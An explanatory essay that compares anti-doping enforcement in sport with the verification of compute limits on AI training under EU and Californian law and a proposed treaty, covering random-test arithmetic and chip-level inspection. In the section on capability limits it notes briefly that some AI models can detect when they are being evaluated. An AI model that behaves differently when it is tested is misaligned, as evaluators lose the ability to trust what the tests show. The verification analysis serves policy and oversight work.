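# What Enforcement of Enhancement Bans in Sport Teaches about Verifying AI Limits

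## How doping bans are enforced and what limits on AI would have to verify

Doping is the use of a substance or method that the rules of sport prohibit, usually to improve performance. Sports bodies have tried to stop it for more than half a century, mainly by testing athletes' urine and blood. Some athletes have a lot to gain from cheating, and a few have had help from a team doctor or a government. This record of evasion is relevant to artificial intelligence because laws in Europe and California now impose duties on developers of the largest AI models, and some researchers want a treaty that would ban training such models. A treaty would need verification, a way for one party to gain justified confidence that another is complying. Applying lessons from sport to AI is largely inference, and the inference is stronger on some points than on others.

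### The rulebook

The *World Anti-Doping Code* (2021) sets out the anti-doping rules shared across sports. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has revised the Code several times since it first took effect in 2004. The 2021 version applies until the end of 2026. WADA approved its successor in December 2025, and it comes into force on 1 January 2027, according to Australia's anti-doping agency, Sport Integrity Australia.

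The Code defines doping as any of eleven violations. Besides a positive test, these include refusing to give a sample, tampering with any part of the process, trafficking, and helping someone else to dope. Threatening or punishing a person who reports doping in good faith is also a violation.

WADA publishes the Prohibited List of banned drugs and methods at least once a year. A substance qualifies if it meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it may endanger the athlete's health, or its use offends what the Code calls the spirit of sport. Anything that can mask another prohibited drug also qualifies. Some bans apply all year and others only in competition. WADA can name a drug individually or ban a whole category, such as anabolic agents, and an athlete cannot argue at a hearing that a drug does not belong on the List. Hearings therefore focus on whether the drug was in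 the athlete's body and how it got there.

### One sample, from the doorbell to the ban

Doping control officers know where to find leading athletes because these athletes belong to a "registered testing pool" and must report their whereabouts in advance. Three missed tests or faulty reports within twelve months count as a violation, even if no test finds a drug. Any organisation with authority over an athlete can demand a sample at any time and place, though between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. it should normally have a serious and specific suspicion. WADA's *Doping Control* (2009), a leaflet for athletes, lists three ways organisations choose whom to test: at random, by a fixed criterion such as finishing position, or by targeting a particular person.

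USADA's *Urine Sample Collection Process*, a guide from the national agency of the United States, describes what happens next. The athlete has had no warning, and the officer or a chaperone keeps them in direct sight from the moment of notification. The athlete picks one of several sealed vessels and inspects it for tampering. They then raise their shirt and lower their trousers so that someone of the same gender can clearly see them provide at least 90 millilitres of urine. Next, the athlete picks a kit containing bottles marked A and B, divides the urine between them and seals both. The officer does not handle the equipment unless the athlete asks. The procedure is undignified, but the watching makes it hard for the athlete to substitute somebody else's urine, and the athlete's control of the bottles makes it hard to claim later that the officer spiked them.

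The bottles travel to the laboratory under a code number, without the athlete's name. To prove the presence of a drug, an anti-doping organisation must use a laboratory that WADA has accredited or otherwise approved. The laboratory analyses the A sample and stores the B sample, and UK Anti-Doping tells athletes that storage can last up to ten years. If the A sample contains a prohibited substance, the laboratory reports an "adverse analytical finding". The violation is proved once the B sample confirms the result or the athlete waives the second analysis. Even after a negative result, the organisation that collected the sample, or WADA, can order new analyses of a stored sample. WADA can also take physical possession of any sample without notice.

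Under the principle of strict liability, an athlete's intent doesn't affect whether a violation occurred. UK Anti-Doping's *The World Anti-Doping Code* explains that athletes are responsible for any prohibited substance in their system, however it got there. For most substances, any reported quantity is enough to establish a violation. The rule is harsh on someone who swallowed a contaminated supplement, but without it a testing body would have to prove what an athlete knew, often with only a urine sample as evidence.

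The anti-doping organisation still has to prove the violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of a hearing panel, a standard between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The panel presumes that the laboratory followed its procedures. If the athlete shows a departure from those procedures that could reasonably have caused the finding, the organisation has to prove that the departure did not cause it. WADA's Code also allows an organisation to prove drug use by any reliable means, including confessions, witnesses, documents and a series of blood values, so a case can succeed without a positive test.

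Athletes who need a prohibited drug for medical reasons can apply for a therapeutic use exemption. If it is granted, finding the drug in their sample is not a violation. International-level athletes apply to their federation, and others apply to their national agency. WADA can review and reverse the decision.

The length of the ban depends on the athlete's fault. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* sets out a starting point of four years for drugs that people rarely take except to improve performance. Under the new Code, the ban can fall to two years if reliable scientific evidence shows that the finding is inconsistent with intentional use. An athlete who traces the drug to contamination can receive anything from a reprimand to a two-year ban. WADA acknowledges in the guide that contamination is a real problem, that it is also a favourite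 excuse of athletes who doped, and that panels have handled it inconsistently.

Final appeals go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), an independent arbitration body. International-level athletes can appeal there directly. From 2027, other athletes can also appeal to CAS after an appeal at national level. WADA can appeal in its own right if it thinks a national tribunal has been too lenient.

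### Who does what

The International Testing Agency (ITA) explains on its website that WADA writes the rules, accredits the laboratories and monitors compliance, but does not run testing programmes for the organisations that have signed the Code. These signatories are the international federations that govern each sport, the organisers of major events, the national anti-doping agencies and the national Olympic committees. Their powers overlap. A national agency can test its country's athletes and anyone else present there, a federation can test its sport's athletes across borders, and an event organiser can test everyone who enters.

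The ITA is a not-for-profit foundation in Lausanne that does this work for bodies that prefer to delegate it, and it has more than 60 partners. The weightlifting federation, the IWF, has handed it test planning, testing, medical exemptions, results management and long-term sample storage. The idea for such an agency arose during the Russian doping scandal, when the International Olympic Committee wanted a tester independent of federations and national laboratories, according to *New drug testing agency aims to restore trust in sport*, an AFP report in The News International.

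Independence matters because a federation that catches its biggest star damages its own product, and a national agency that does its job well reduces its country's medal count. In its guide to the 2027 Code, WADA acknowledges that stakeholders suspect one another of favouring their own top athletes, and says it has seen the problem in some cases from national tribunals. The new rules bar anyone who helps run a national sports body, or a government department responsible for sport, from a national agency's operational work.

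### What there is to measure in AI

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little during training until the model's outputs improve. Each adjustment takes an enormous number of simple additions and multiplications. Engineers count them in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and call the total the training compute. The total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which is in FLOP *per second*. The two are related as distance is to speed:

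training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved)

The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is the standard chip for comparison. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in a fast, low-precision number format. These chips would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. By the same arithmetic, they would need two centuries to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer who wanted to finish in a hundred days would need nearly 12,000 chips.

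Inspectors have something to look for because frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, depends on thousands of specialised chips in one place or closely linked. The chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, and the buildings that house them use a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues, who favour a treaty, estimate that sites with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

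A limit on AI can take two forms. A compute cap forbids training above a stated number of FLOP, or requires approval for it. A capability restriction limits what a model may be able to do, however much compute was used to train it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate capability, because they worry about dangerous abilities. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas developers can estimate FLOP in advance. Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, can't be run until there is a model to test, and some models can detect that they are being tested.

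Doping rules are closer to a compute cap than to a capability restriction. The Prohibited List bans inputs, and no federation disqualifies a sprinter for running too fast, so a capability restriction has no real counterpart in the Code. This comparison is an inference from the two sets of rules, and it is imperfect because taking the drug is itself the offence in sport, while nobody objects to computation in itself. A compute cap makes sense only as long as compute remains a fair proxy for dangerous ability, and it becomes a worse proxy each year as training methods improve.

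### The thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, online edition current to July 2026). The European Commission's guidelines (2025) define systemic risks as risks specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. A model above the threshold is still legal, but its developer has extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer of a model above the threshold can contest the classification with evidence of what the model can do. Developers must notify the Commission within two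 weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that they will, according to *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* (AlgeriaTech).

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and other modifications towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Any developer above it must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but they mostly decide what it contains. An analysis of an earlier version of the bill for the California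 State Assembly called the approach "light-touch" and noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans.

Both laws rely first on the developer's own count of its FLOP. California's legislators seem to have seen the difficulty. From January 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

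The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute aims to prevent anyone from building AI far beyond human ability, which researchers at the American organisation argue could lead to human extinction. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To get approval, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing before training began.

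By the paper's count, between 50 and 100 existing models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, and no treaty could recall them, so the draft instead limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP.

To make the caps verifiable, the treaty would also regulate chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to locate and register these clusters and would then update the register at least every 90 days. The threshold of 16 is a compromise. A permitted, unmonitored cluster could still cross the 10²² line in about a week, but Scher and colleagues accept this because reaching the prohibited level would take two years. They also accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist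 yet. Existing law mostly requires developers to report. The treaty's prohibitions would give them a much stronger reason to cheat than reporting rules do, a problem doping control has always faced because it also enforces prohibitions.

### Where the two systems match

| In sport | In AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete | Developer | Loosely. A developer is an organisation, often with many staff who could talk. |
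| Urine or blood sample | Training record (code, data, logs of chip use) | Loosely. A body produces the sample; the developer produces the record. |
| Whereabouts report | Register of chip clusters | Fairly closely. Both tell inspectors where to look. |
| Accredited laboratory | Inspector at the data centre | Loosely. The laboratory works on a coded sample; the inspector knows whose site it is. |
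| National agency | Host government | Loosely. Both may want their own side to win, but a government also controls access to the site. |
| Medical exemption | Exception for safe uses, such as medical AI | Fairly closely. |

The most important comparison is between an athlete's urine sample and a developer's training record. An athlete can dilute or swap urine but can't fabricate it, whereas a developer could in principle fabricate an entire log. This is why proposals like the treaty focus so heavily on the chips themselves.

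The table also leaves out a difference in enforcement. Athletes accept the Code as a condition of taking part, and the most severe penalty in sport is exclusion from competition. A developer or country that leaves an AI agreement still has its chips and can keep training models. Scher and colleagues propose export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt the project. All of these are slower and more dangerous than barring an athlete from competing.

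Four problems from the history of doping could plausibly recur with AI. The first is that detection lags behind new methods. Chemists and doctors find methods that laboratories cannot yet detect, and AI developers might likewise find ways of training that inspectors do not know to look for. The second is state-run evasion, in which the authority responsible for catching cheats protects them. An AI treaty would be more exposed to this than sport is, because governments would be the parties to it and some would have strategic reasons to break it.

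Doping control has also depended heavily on whistleblowers, insiders who report a violation to an outside authority or the press, and its rules increasingly reflect that. Under the 2027 Code, an athlete can have up to 15 per cent of a ban suspended for valuable information, even if it falls short of the full assistance that earns larger reductions. The draft treaty also includes protected reporting channels and incentives for informants. It is much less certain that people inside a secret national AI project would come forward than that a cyclist's teammate would.

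Lastly, proof of doping often comes years late. Sport can tolerate this to some extent, because stored samples can still be tested and organisers can take back medals. If an AI model were found to violate a limit years later, its developer would already have used it, and others might have copied it.

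## The 2011 athletics championships in Daegu: how much random testing misses

Test results can't show how common doping is, because an athlete who beats the test gets the same result as one who never doped. In 2011 WADA brought together researchers to measure it another way. They surveyed the athletes at that year's World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, using a method designed so that no answer could incriminate anyone. They estimated that more than four in ten had doped in the past year. Only 0.5% of the drug tests at the championships were positive, according to the University of Tübingen, where the survey's lead author works.

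### Asking without finding out

Few athletes admit to doping when asked directly. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of elite German athletes in which 0.2% did, compared with an estimated 6.8% when the format hid their individual answers.

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) used a format of this kind in Daegu. Six fieldworkers with tablet computers approached 1,290 of the 1,841 registered athletes in the athletes' village, especially in its cafeteria, and 1,203 agreed to take part. A machine error lost one set of answers.

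On the tablet, the athlete first read an instruction to think of someone whose date of birth they knew, without naming the person. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of the month, the athlete was to answer Question A, which was whether it was in the first half of the year. If it fell between the 11th and the 31st, the athlete was to answer Question B, which was whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. Both questions were on the same screen, above one pair of "yes" and "no" buttons. A "yes" could therefore mean either that the athlete had doped or that the birthday was in the first ten days of a month from January to June.

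Nobody can decode a single answer, but the total is easy to decode. About two thirds of athletes should get Question B and one third Question A, and about half of those with Question A should truthfully say "yes". So:

share answering "yes" = (2/3 × share who doped) + (1/3 × 1/2)

In Daegu, 45.8% of respondents answered "yes". The birthday question accounts for 16.7 percentage points of that. Dividing the remaining 29.1 points by two thirds gives an estimate of 43.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39.4% to 47.9%. The same survey at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha that December gave an estimate of 57.1%.

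### How far to trust the 43.6%

The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation. Athletes who misread the screen, lied or pressed a button just to get rid of the fieldworker could have introduced much larger errors.

Automatic "yes" answers are the most serious worry. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues calculate in their appendix that the true figure would be 34.7% if 10% of athletes had pressed "yes" without reading, and 8.9% if 30% had. The tablets had timed every answer, so the researchers could remove the fastest ones, assuming that careless people answer quickly. Without the fastest 30%, the estimate fell to 31.4%, and it changed little when they removed more. This is why they later described the result as "at least 30%". Lying would make the estimate too low. If three in ten dopers who got Question B falsely answered "no", the true figure would be above 60%.

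A second format that the team tried on the same athletes raised a bigger challenge. Athletes saw five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. "0" and "5" shared a button, so nobody had to admit to all five. If everyone had followed the instructions, about 6% of athletes would have pressed that button, but nearly 13% did. Petróczi, who had worked on the original survey, and her colleagues fitted a model in which some athletes ignored the instructions and picked a low number. They estimated that 32% of athletes did this and that 21.2% had doped, with an interval from 9.7% to 32.7%.

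Some later writers called this a re-analysis of the original data, but Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) object in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that it uses a separate set of answers. They also point out that in Doha the second format put the share of athletes taking dietary supplements at 8.6%, while other research puts it at around 70%. Perhaps athletes lost count while adding up the statements in their heads. A model that allows for such mistakes gives a doping rate of at least 36.7% in Daegu. It fits both sets of Doha answers better than the rival model but fits the Daegu answers worse, so the rate remains uncertain.

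The format seems to explain much of the difference. *Hidden figures* describes another study in which the same people answered both formats, and the estimates were 55.4% and 12.8%. Most surveys elsewhere also give lower figures than the first Daegu estimate. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, pooled 34 studies and estimated past-year doping at between 8.7% and 15.5%, depending on the type of athlete. Few of those studies covered a world championship, where the rewards are greater. The best guess for Daegu is probably below 43.6%, but even 21.2% is about forty times the rate of positive tests there.

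### What the laboratories find

The worldwide rate isn't much higher. In 2024, 0.78% of samples contained a prohibited substance, according to WADA figures quoted in the French anti-doping agency's *Activity Report 2025* (AFLD, 2026). Some countries have much higher rates, such as India, whose agency had 260 positives from 7,113 samples that year, or 3.7%, according to Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025).

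More testing has not produced many more positives. In *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport*, Lauritzen and Solheim (2024) found that the number of samples rose by 35% between 2012 and 2019, while positives rose by 6%. The two researchers, who work for Norway's anti-doping agency, suggest that extra testing may have deterred some athletes. Dopers may also have become better at avoiding detection. In weightlifting, positives fell from 28 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and seven in 2025 (IWF, 2026), but the count alone can't show whether fewer lifters are doping or more are evading detection.

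David Howman chairs the Athletics Integrity Unit, which polices doping in athletics. He told the World Conference on Doping in Sport that the fight had "stalled". He said his unit has a record of identifying cheats but is "not catching enough of them", according to Nation's *Anti-doping system has 'stalled' as elite cheats slip through net*.

Part of the gap between surveys and tests, though, arises because surveys count athletes while laboratories count samples. In an example from Lauritzen and Solheim, twenty athletes provide 200 samples in a year and one sample is positive, so the rate is 0.5% of samples but 5% of athletes. The Daegu survey also asked about a whole year, whereas a urine test can only detect what is still in the body that day.

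### The arithmetic of a random test

Suppose an athlete takes a drug once a week, and a test can find it for one day afterwards. This day is the drug's detection window. A test on a random day has a one in seven chance of falling inside it. If the test then works half the time, the chance *q* that one test catches the athlete is 1/7 × 1/2, or about 0.07. The athlete escapes one test with probability 1 − *q* and escapes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so

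chance of being caught at least once = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Ten tests catch this athlete 52% of the time. But athletes can choose when to dope, and they know when the big competitions are and that testers don't normally come at night. Some also take very small doses, which clear the body sooner. If such precautions reduce *q* to 0.01, ten tests catch the athlete only 10% of the time.

| Random tests in a year | Caught if *q* is 0.07 | Caught if *q* is 0.01 |
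|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 3% |
| 10 | 52% | 10% |
| 50 | 98% | 39% |

Three tests a year is realistic. In 2025 testers took 5,345 samples from 1,786 athletes in swimming and the other aquatic sports, or about three per athlete, according to the Aquatics Integrity Unit's *2025 Anti-Doping Testing Statistics* (2026).

The Daegu figures allow a rough check on *q*. If only dopers tested positive, and testers chose athletes without regard to who was doping, *q* was the positive rate divided by the share of dopers. This is about 0.011 with the higher survey estimate and 0.024 with the lower one. Both values are much closer to the careful athlete's *q* than to the careless athlete's.

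The formula also assumes that each test has an independent chance of detecting doping. If no laboratory can detect the drug, *q* is zero and no number of tests will find it.

Hermann and Henneberg (2014), in *Anti-Doping Systems in Sports are Doomed to Fail*, reach a gloomier result by a different calculation. They multiply four numbers: the detection window as a fraction of a week, the sensitivity of the test, how regularly the athlete dopes, and the number of tests per week. With a 48-hour window, 40% sensitivity, weekly doping and roughly one test a month, the product is 0.029. They treat this as the chance that a single test succeeds, multiply it by 12 tests, and conclude that a year of testing catches about a third of such dopers.

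This calculation counts the frequency of testing twice, because the 0.029 already includes it. That figure is the chance of being caught in a given week. The chance per test is 0.286 × 0.4, or 0.11, and twelve tests would catch the athlete about 77% of the time. The mistake also undermines the paper's suggestion that the vast majority of athletes may be doping in a sport where 2.9% of tests are positive. On the paper's assumptions, the share would be about a quarter.

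Random testing still performs poorly after the sum is corrected. Hermann and Henneberg found that some athletes are tested only twice a year, which would catch the same doper about 22% of the time, and their example assumes the doper doesn't time the doses to avoid detection. Their point about cost is also partly right. They estimate that catching every doper would take 16 to 50 tests per athlete each year, at about $25,000 per athlete, although no number of random tests can guarantee catching everyone. Henneberg estimated the cost for Germany's 4,000 official athletes at more than €84 million a year, according to Asian Scientist's *Anti-Doping Efforts In Sports Doomed To Fail* (2013). The German anti-doping agency's annual revenue at the time was €4.5 million.

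Raising *q* is usually a better use of money than raising *n*. Ten tests at a *q* of 0.07 are about as effective as 74 tests at 0.01. Lauritzen and Solheim therefore recommend that agencies trying to catch dopers spend more on intelligence about whom to test and when, even if they have to collect fewer samples.

### When cheating pays

Testing doesn't need to catch everyone if it frightens enough people. Suppose an athlete gains *G* by doping undetected, and loses the gain and suffers a penalty *L* if caught. If the chance of being caught is *p*, doping pays on average when (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. To deter it, the penalty must be larger than

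*G* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

When *p* is 52%, a penalty slightly smaller than the gain is enough to deter doping. At 10% the penalty has to be nine times the gain, and at 3% it has to be 32 times. Sport can't raise penalties that far. A four-year ban is a severe penalty for a young champion but a much smaller one for an athlete who planned to retire next season. Lauritzen and Solheim cite an estimate that sanctions start to deter when people believe they have at least a 30% chance of punishment. Reaching 30% takes five tests a year if *q* is 0.07 and 36 if it is 0.01. Because deterrence depends on what athletes believe, a testing programme with a fearsome reputation can deter more than its real detection rate would justify.

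The gain from doping also depends on what rivals do. Suppose two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth 10. If both are clean, each can expect 5. If only one dopes, that athlete wins. If both dope, their chances are even again, but each is worse off by, say, 2 because of the harm to their health and the risk of a ban. The table shows the result for one of the athletes.

| | Rival stays clean | Rival dopes |
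|---|---|---|
| Athlete stays clean | 5 | 0 |
| Athlete dopes | 8 | 3 |

Doping is worth 3 more than staying clean, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both dope and get 3 each, when they would have got 5 each by staying clean. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the security writer Bruce Schneier (2012) applied it to doping. Testing can break the dilemma by raising the expected cost of doping above 5, which makes staying clean the better choice whatever the rival does.

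The model explains why athletes who would rather compete clean might welcome intrusive tests if their rivals face them too. But it assumes that athletes choose freely whether to dope. Readers of Schneier's essay objected that a cyclist may have to do what the team decides, and that an athlete from a dictatorship may have no say.

AI developers could face a similar dilemma if each would accept a limit but feared that a competitor would secretly exceed it. This is an inference, and the numbers would be different. A sprinter who finishes second can race again next year, but a government might risk almost any penalty if it believed that the first country to build a much more powerful AI would gain a permanent advantage.

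### Checking chips at random

The same arithmetic is much more favourable to inspectors of AI chips. Suppose they have a register of declared chips and check some at random for use in a forbidden training run. If 1% of the chips are being used this way and a check always reveals it, *q* is 0.01, the same as for the careful doper. After 300 checks the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. Nobody could test an athlete 300 times a year, but 300 chips is a small sample from a large data centre.

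The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips breaking the rule and hardly at all on the size of the register. A hundred-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need nearly 12,000 H100s, or about 1% of a register of 1.2 million, so 300 checks would probably expose it. The draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is much harder to police. A hundred-day run just over the cap needs only about 120 chips, or 0.01% of the same register. Three hundred checks would have a 3% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 checks.

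Sampling has some advantages with AI chips that it lacks in sport. Inspectors need to catch only one chip in a forbidden run, because it can lead them to the thousands working with it, whereas catching one doped runner reveals little about the next. There are also far fewer owners of large clusters than elite athletes, and the chips sit in racks at a known address. But a company or government that owns 100,000 chips can afford much better help with cheating than a cyclist can.

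A chip can also switch tasks in seconds. If inspectors could see only what a chip was doing when they checked it, the detection window would be shorter than for any drug, and the owner could stop a forbidden run when they arrived. Inspectors therefore need a record of the chip's past work that the owner can't easily fake.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors check such records by rerunning part of the declared training, and later proposals have built on this idea. A developer normally saves copies of a model as training proceeds. An inspector can take one copy, use the declared code and data to rerun the short stretch of training that followed, and check whether the result matches the next copy, allowing for small rounding differences. If the developer invented that stretch of the record, the two shouldn't match. By rerunning stretches chosen at random, the inspector can check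 a long record with a small part of the original computation. Doping control has no comparable check, because a laboratory can't rerun an earlier period of an athlete's life.

A successful rerun shows that the declared work could have produced the model, but not that the chips did nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore combines reruns with "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, inspectors verify as many entries as they can, and the owner must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The standard would have to be strict, because in the example with 1.2 million chips, 1% of the chip-hours would be enough for an entire run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

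None of this is ready to use against a determined state, and Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they review to need years of development. Reruns expose a developer's code and data, so they would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also discuss secure processors attached to each chip, which could save snapshots of its memory to compare with the declared work. Another option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a large training run. Training spread over many sites is also a problem, because several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a run that none could manage alone.

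All these calculations assume that the register is complete. If an owner keeps 12,000 chips off it, as smugglers of export-controlled chips have reason to do, inspectors could check every registered chip and still find nothing wrong.

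## Erythropoietin and the designer steroid THG: banned drugs that no test could find

Erythropoietin (EPO) was well known in professional cycling, yet for a decade after the Olympic ban athletes could use it with no risk of a positive test. Few people outside a small circle of coaches and athletes had heard of the steroid tetrahydrogestrinone (THG) until 2003, when one of those coaches mailed a used syringe to the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA).

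### A hormone that the body also makes

EPO is a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. American regulators approved a manufactured version in 1989 for patients with severe anaemia and kidney disease (Saugy and Leuenberger, 2020, *Anti-doping*). EPO can raise an athlete's maximum oxygen uptake by about a tenth. In cycling, good climbers suddenly became good time triallists, and riders who disliked the drug took it to keep up with their own team leader. It was also dangerous, because extra red cells thicken the blood. Some riders got up at night to do push-ups because they feared their hearts would stop.

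The International Ski Federation banned EPO in 1988 and the International Olympic Committee followed in 1990, when no test could detect the drug in blood or urine (Wide, Wikström and Eriksson, 2003, *A New Principle Suggested for Detection of Darbepoetin-α (NESP) Doping*). The body makes its own EPO, so finding the hormone in a sample does not prove doping. Testers had to distinguish manufactured EPO from natural EPO, or else infer doping from changes in the blood.

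In May 1996, Martial Saugy's laboratory in Lausanne began taking blood samples from riders at the Tour de Romandie, but a lawyer for the riders' association stopped the study because the riders had not consented. The team had to destroy the samples. A month later the riders agreed to a second attempt, and the researchers collected 80 samples at the Tour de Suisse. None of the measurements, however far outside the normal range, would have convinced a disciplinary panel.

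The Olympic committee helped fund an Italian professor who was supposed to develop a test. Prosecutors later charged him with sporting fraud in an investigation into EPO use by athletes, but the case lapsed in 2003 because it had taken too long.

### Doping up to the limit

As a stopgap, cycling's governing body, the UCI, introduced a limit on haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells occupy. From March 1997, a man with a reading above 50%, or a woman above 47%, could not race for about two weeks. The ski federation had introduced a similar limit on haemoglobin a few months earlier. Officials presented the cycling limit as a health measure, so a rider who exceeded it had not committed a doping offence.

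The rule probably saved lives, but it also let riders work out how much EPO they could take. A man with a natural haematocrit of 43% could dose himself up to 49%, and one former rider thought the UCI had in effect legalised the drug up to that point. Most teams already owned a centrifuge for measuring haematocrit. In 1998 the testers found the same model of blood analyser they used in a team's hotel conference room, and learned that all the major teams had bought one so that their readings would match the official ones.

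Athletes who exceeded the limit could dilute their blood with a saline infusion, which lowers haematocrit within minutes. Skiers used hydroxyethyl starch, a plasma expander, for the same purpose. At the 2001 world championships in Lahti, six Finnish skiers tested positive for the starch. They didn't know that a laboratory in Cologne had developed a test for it, because the laboratory had published the method with little publicity.

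The limit also caught some riders who had not doped. About 2.5% of normal men have a haematocrit above 50%, according to *Doping and anti-doping in cycling*, and riders who could show that theirs was naturally high eventually obtained certificates.

The best evidence of EPO use in those years came from a customs search. Just before the 1998 Tour de France, officers stopped an employee of the Festina team at the Belgian border and found a large supply of EPO and other drugs in the car boot. Play the Game's *Doping* recounts how the scandal led to the conference that created WADA.

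### Telling the copy from the original

Françoise Lasne and Jacques de Ceaurriz, at the French anti-doping laboratory, published a urine test for EPO in 2000 that relies on the sugar chains attached to the protein. Manufacturers produce the drug in cultured animal cells, which attach slightly different sugars than human cells do, giving the drug a different electric charge from natural EPO.

A technician concentrates the urine and places it on a gel that is more acidic at one end than at the other. An electric field pulls each molecule along the gel until it reaches its isoelectric point, the pH at which its positive and negative charges balance. The technician then uses antibodies to make the EPO visible as a ladder of bands. Purified natural EPO settles between about pH 3.9 and 4.4, and manufactured EPO between about 4.4 and 5.1. Because a higher pH is less acidic, an injection shifts the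 ladder towards the less acidic end of the gel.

Lasne and de Ceaurriz measured the total EPO in 102 frozen urine samples from the 1998 Tour de France. They found 28 above the normal range and tested the 14 highest with the new procedure. All 14 showed the pattern of the manufactured drug.

The Olympic committee used the test at Sydney in 2000, together with a blood test, and found no positives. The first two positives came at the Belgian spring races of 2001, after Saugy's laboratory had begun using blood readings to choose whose urine to analyse. That was eleven years after the Olympic ban and thirteen years after the skiing ban.

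The urine test could detect little after about a week, but the extra red cells last much longer, so riders adapted again by switching to very small doses and blood transfusions. Saugy and Leuenberger trace this switch in the riders' reticulocytes, or young red cells. The share of these cells fell between 2001 and 2003, as it does when the body slows its own production after a transfusion. EPO has remained in use, and *Annual Banned‐Substance Review 18th Edition*, which covers 2024 and 2025, notes that drugs of this family still appear in WADA's statistics.

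### A syringe in the post

On 5 June 2003 an anonymous caller told USADA that Victor Conte was distributing an undetectable steroid to athletes. Conte ran the Bay Area Laboratory Co-Operative (BALCO), a supplements company in California. A syringe arrived the next day, and USADA sent part of its residue to Don Catlin's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Catlin's staff soon found that the usual screen had missed THG because the compound broke down during testing. A drug-testing laboratory first treats urine with chemicals that make steroids easier to vaporise. It then runs the sample through a gas chromatograph, which separates compounds by how readily they evaporate. A steroid normally appears as one sharp peak, but THG produced about 25 small peaks that looked nothing like a steroid's.

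The chemists used mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules into fragments and weighs them, to work out a possible structure. They then made that compound and checked that it gave the same fragments. By mid-July they had the structure, which was close to that of gestrinone, a known steroid. USADA had researchers give the drug to a baboon to learn how it would appear in urine.

Catlin hid the work from most of his employees, because athletes would have stopped using the drug if they had learned of the work before he had a test. The US athletics championships took place two weeks after the syringe arrived, and athletes there gave samples believing that nobody could detect THG. On 23 September the laboratory reported five positives. In late October it sent its method to every accredited laboratory in the world.

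The informant was Trevor Graham, a sprint coach, who identified himself in August 2004, minutes after one of his athletes had won the Olympic 100 metres. He said he had just been "doing the right thing" (Arab News, *I Sparked USA Drug Probe*, 2004). A newspaper had already reported another motive, a feud with Conte over money (Sports Illustrated, *Speed for Sale*, 2004). In 2008 a court convicted Graham of lying to federal investigators about the affair, and USADA banned him for life (USADA, 2008).

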